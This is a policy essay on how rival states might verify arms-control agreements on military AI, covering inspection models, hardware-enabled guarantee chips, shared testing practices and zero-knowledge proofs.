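Inspectors looking for undeclared models would need access to places where a country keeps its other military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state can use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race.

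Their model shows how much inspection is enough. Suppose a cheating state has a chance λ of completing a forbidden weapon in a given period, and monitoring has a chance τ of catching it if it has not finished. They assume that a finished weapon becomes known at once, because its owner will want to use it as leverage. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

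[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*,

where *S* is the value that the agreement creates for the two sides together, *G* is what the cheat would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. If *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 20%, monitoring has to catch at least 62.5% of attempts. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to catch 50%, the two sides will not agree, even though both would be better off with a deal.

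The assumption that finished weapons become known is doubtful for AI. A state that had secretly improved its targeting software might say nothing until a war. In this example, monitoring would have to catch 70% of cheating if it were the only way to find out.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, which the United States took as evidence of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers.

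The third period, the Cold War, is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries narrowed the inspections and reached agreement in 1987. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman did not choose them at random, so the cases do not prove that secrecy is usually decisive.

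Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the argument to AI and are pessimistic. They studied how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely each technology is used. Arms control rarely succeeds when the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread, a combination they call the "dead zone". They put AI there because an inspector would need to examine a system's inner workings to learn its purpose, which could expose the many other systems that use the same methods.

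Zero-knowledge proofs weaken part of this argument, because a state can now demonstrate how a declared model behaves without exposing its inner workings. But the proofs don't help inspectors find undeclared models. Large-scale undeclared training is like the battleships, because outsiders have a fair chance of noticing the huge data centre it needs. Small military models are more like the aircraft, because they fit on an ordinary computer and an inspector would have to search military bases to find them.

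Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they possess. For example, two rivals could agree to keep armed drones at least 20 kilometres from their border, and each could check with its own radar. They acknowledge that a state may detect a violation only after the damage is done. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements.

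### Chips that enforce an agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A military data centre with no outside connection might then release only a short, verifiable statement that its work complied with the agreement.

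Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc would then have to trust only its own processor and the device's enclosure. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new devices. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. That is reasonable protection against large-scale cheating, but one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

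Aarne and Petrie consider using the technology to show that a drone needs human approval or respects certain laws of war. They call this "still quite speculative" and list questions they cannot answer. Someone would have to turn the agreement into rules that a chip can check. The chip would have to be hard to replace with an unrestricted one if war broke out, and the other side would have to confirm this without learning too much about the drone. A chip that only reports could stop reporting at any moment. It would also be hard for a chip to detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

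Armed forces would probably dislike the version of the chip that enforces rules, even if it worked. The Pentagon is already under orders to rule out suppliers' kill switches, so it is unlikely to accept a chip that might lock during a battle because of rules a rival helped write. Data centres are a more plausible place to start, because a mistaken shutdown there would be less likely to leave troops undefended.

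### Shared test methods

Rivals can cooperate on testing without inspecting each other. After nearly two years of unofficial talks, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a paper in December 2024 on how to test military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from an American think tank, lists the 22 practices they agreed on. These practices include testing in conditions close to real operations, continuing to test after deployment, and checking whether a system still works when an enemy tries to deceive it.

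The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, recommends choosing test methods according to how far people can interpret the system, especially for autonomous weapons and critical decision aids. It also says testers should determine how well operators can supervise a system under operational conditions. For weapons and decision aids that use generative AI, errors must stay within "negligible limits". The experts proposed no number for these limits, which testers have to specify.

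They suggest that governments publish their criteria for how rigorous tests must be and how serious an accident is, and their procedures for legal reviews. Governments should also consider standards for investigating serious incidents, including who may see classified information and whether an investigation could extend beyond one country. It would be more useful to agree on these standards before an incident like the Minab strike than to argue about them afterwards.

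None of the practices gives one country a right to check another's results. The "verification" in TEVV means engineering verification, not treaty verification. If both rivals on the border published the same test procedure, each would know what the other meant by an error rate of one in 1,000, but not whether the other had run the test or had ignored a bad result.

For some risks this may not matter much. A country that shoots down an airliner by mistake gains nothing and may start a war, so countries have their own reasons to use a better test. They have much less reason to be honest about whether they follow a rule that limits their military power, such as a ban on attacks without human approval. Shared methods would do little to enforce such a rule without inspections.

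The two countries could also try an approach between sharing methods and inspecting weapons. They could assemble a set of radar tracks from civilian airliners, which are not secret. Each country would commit to a model, an independent body would add new tracks, and each country would then publish its model's error rate with a zero-knowledge proof. Each would know that the other had a model capable of meeting the limit, without learning how the model worked or whether it was installed in a battery. They would also gain practice with the proofs before relying on them for anything more dangerous.
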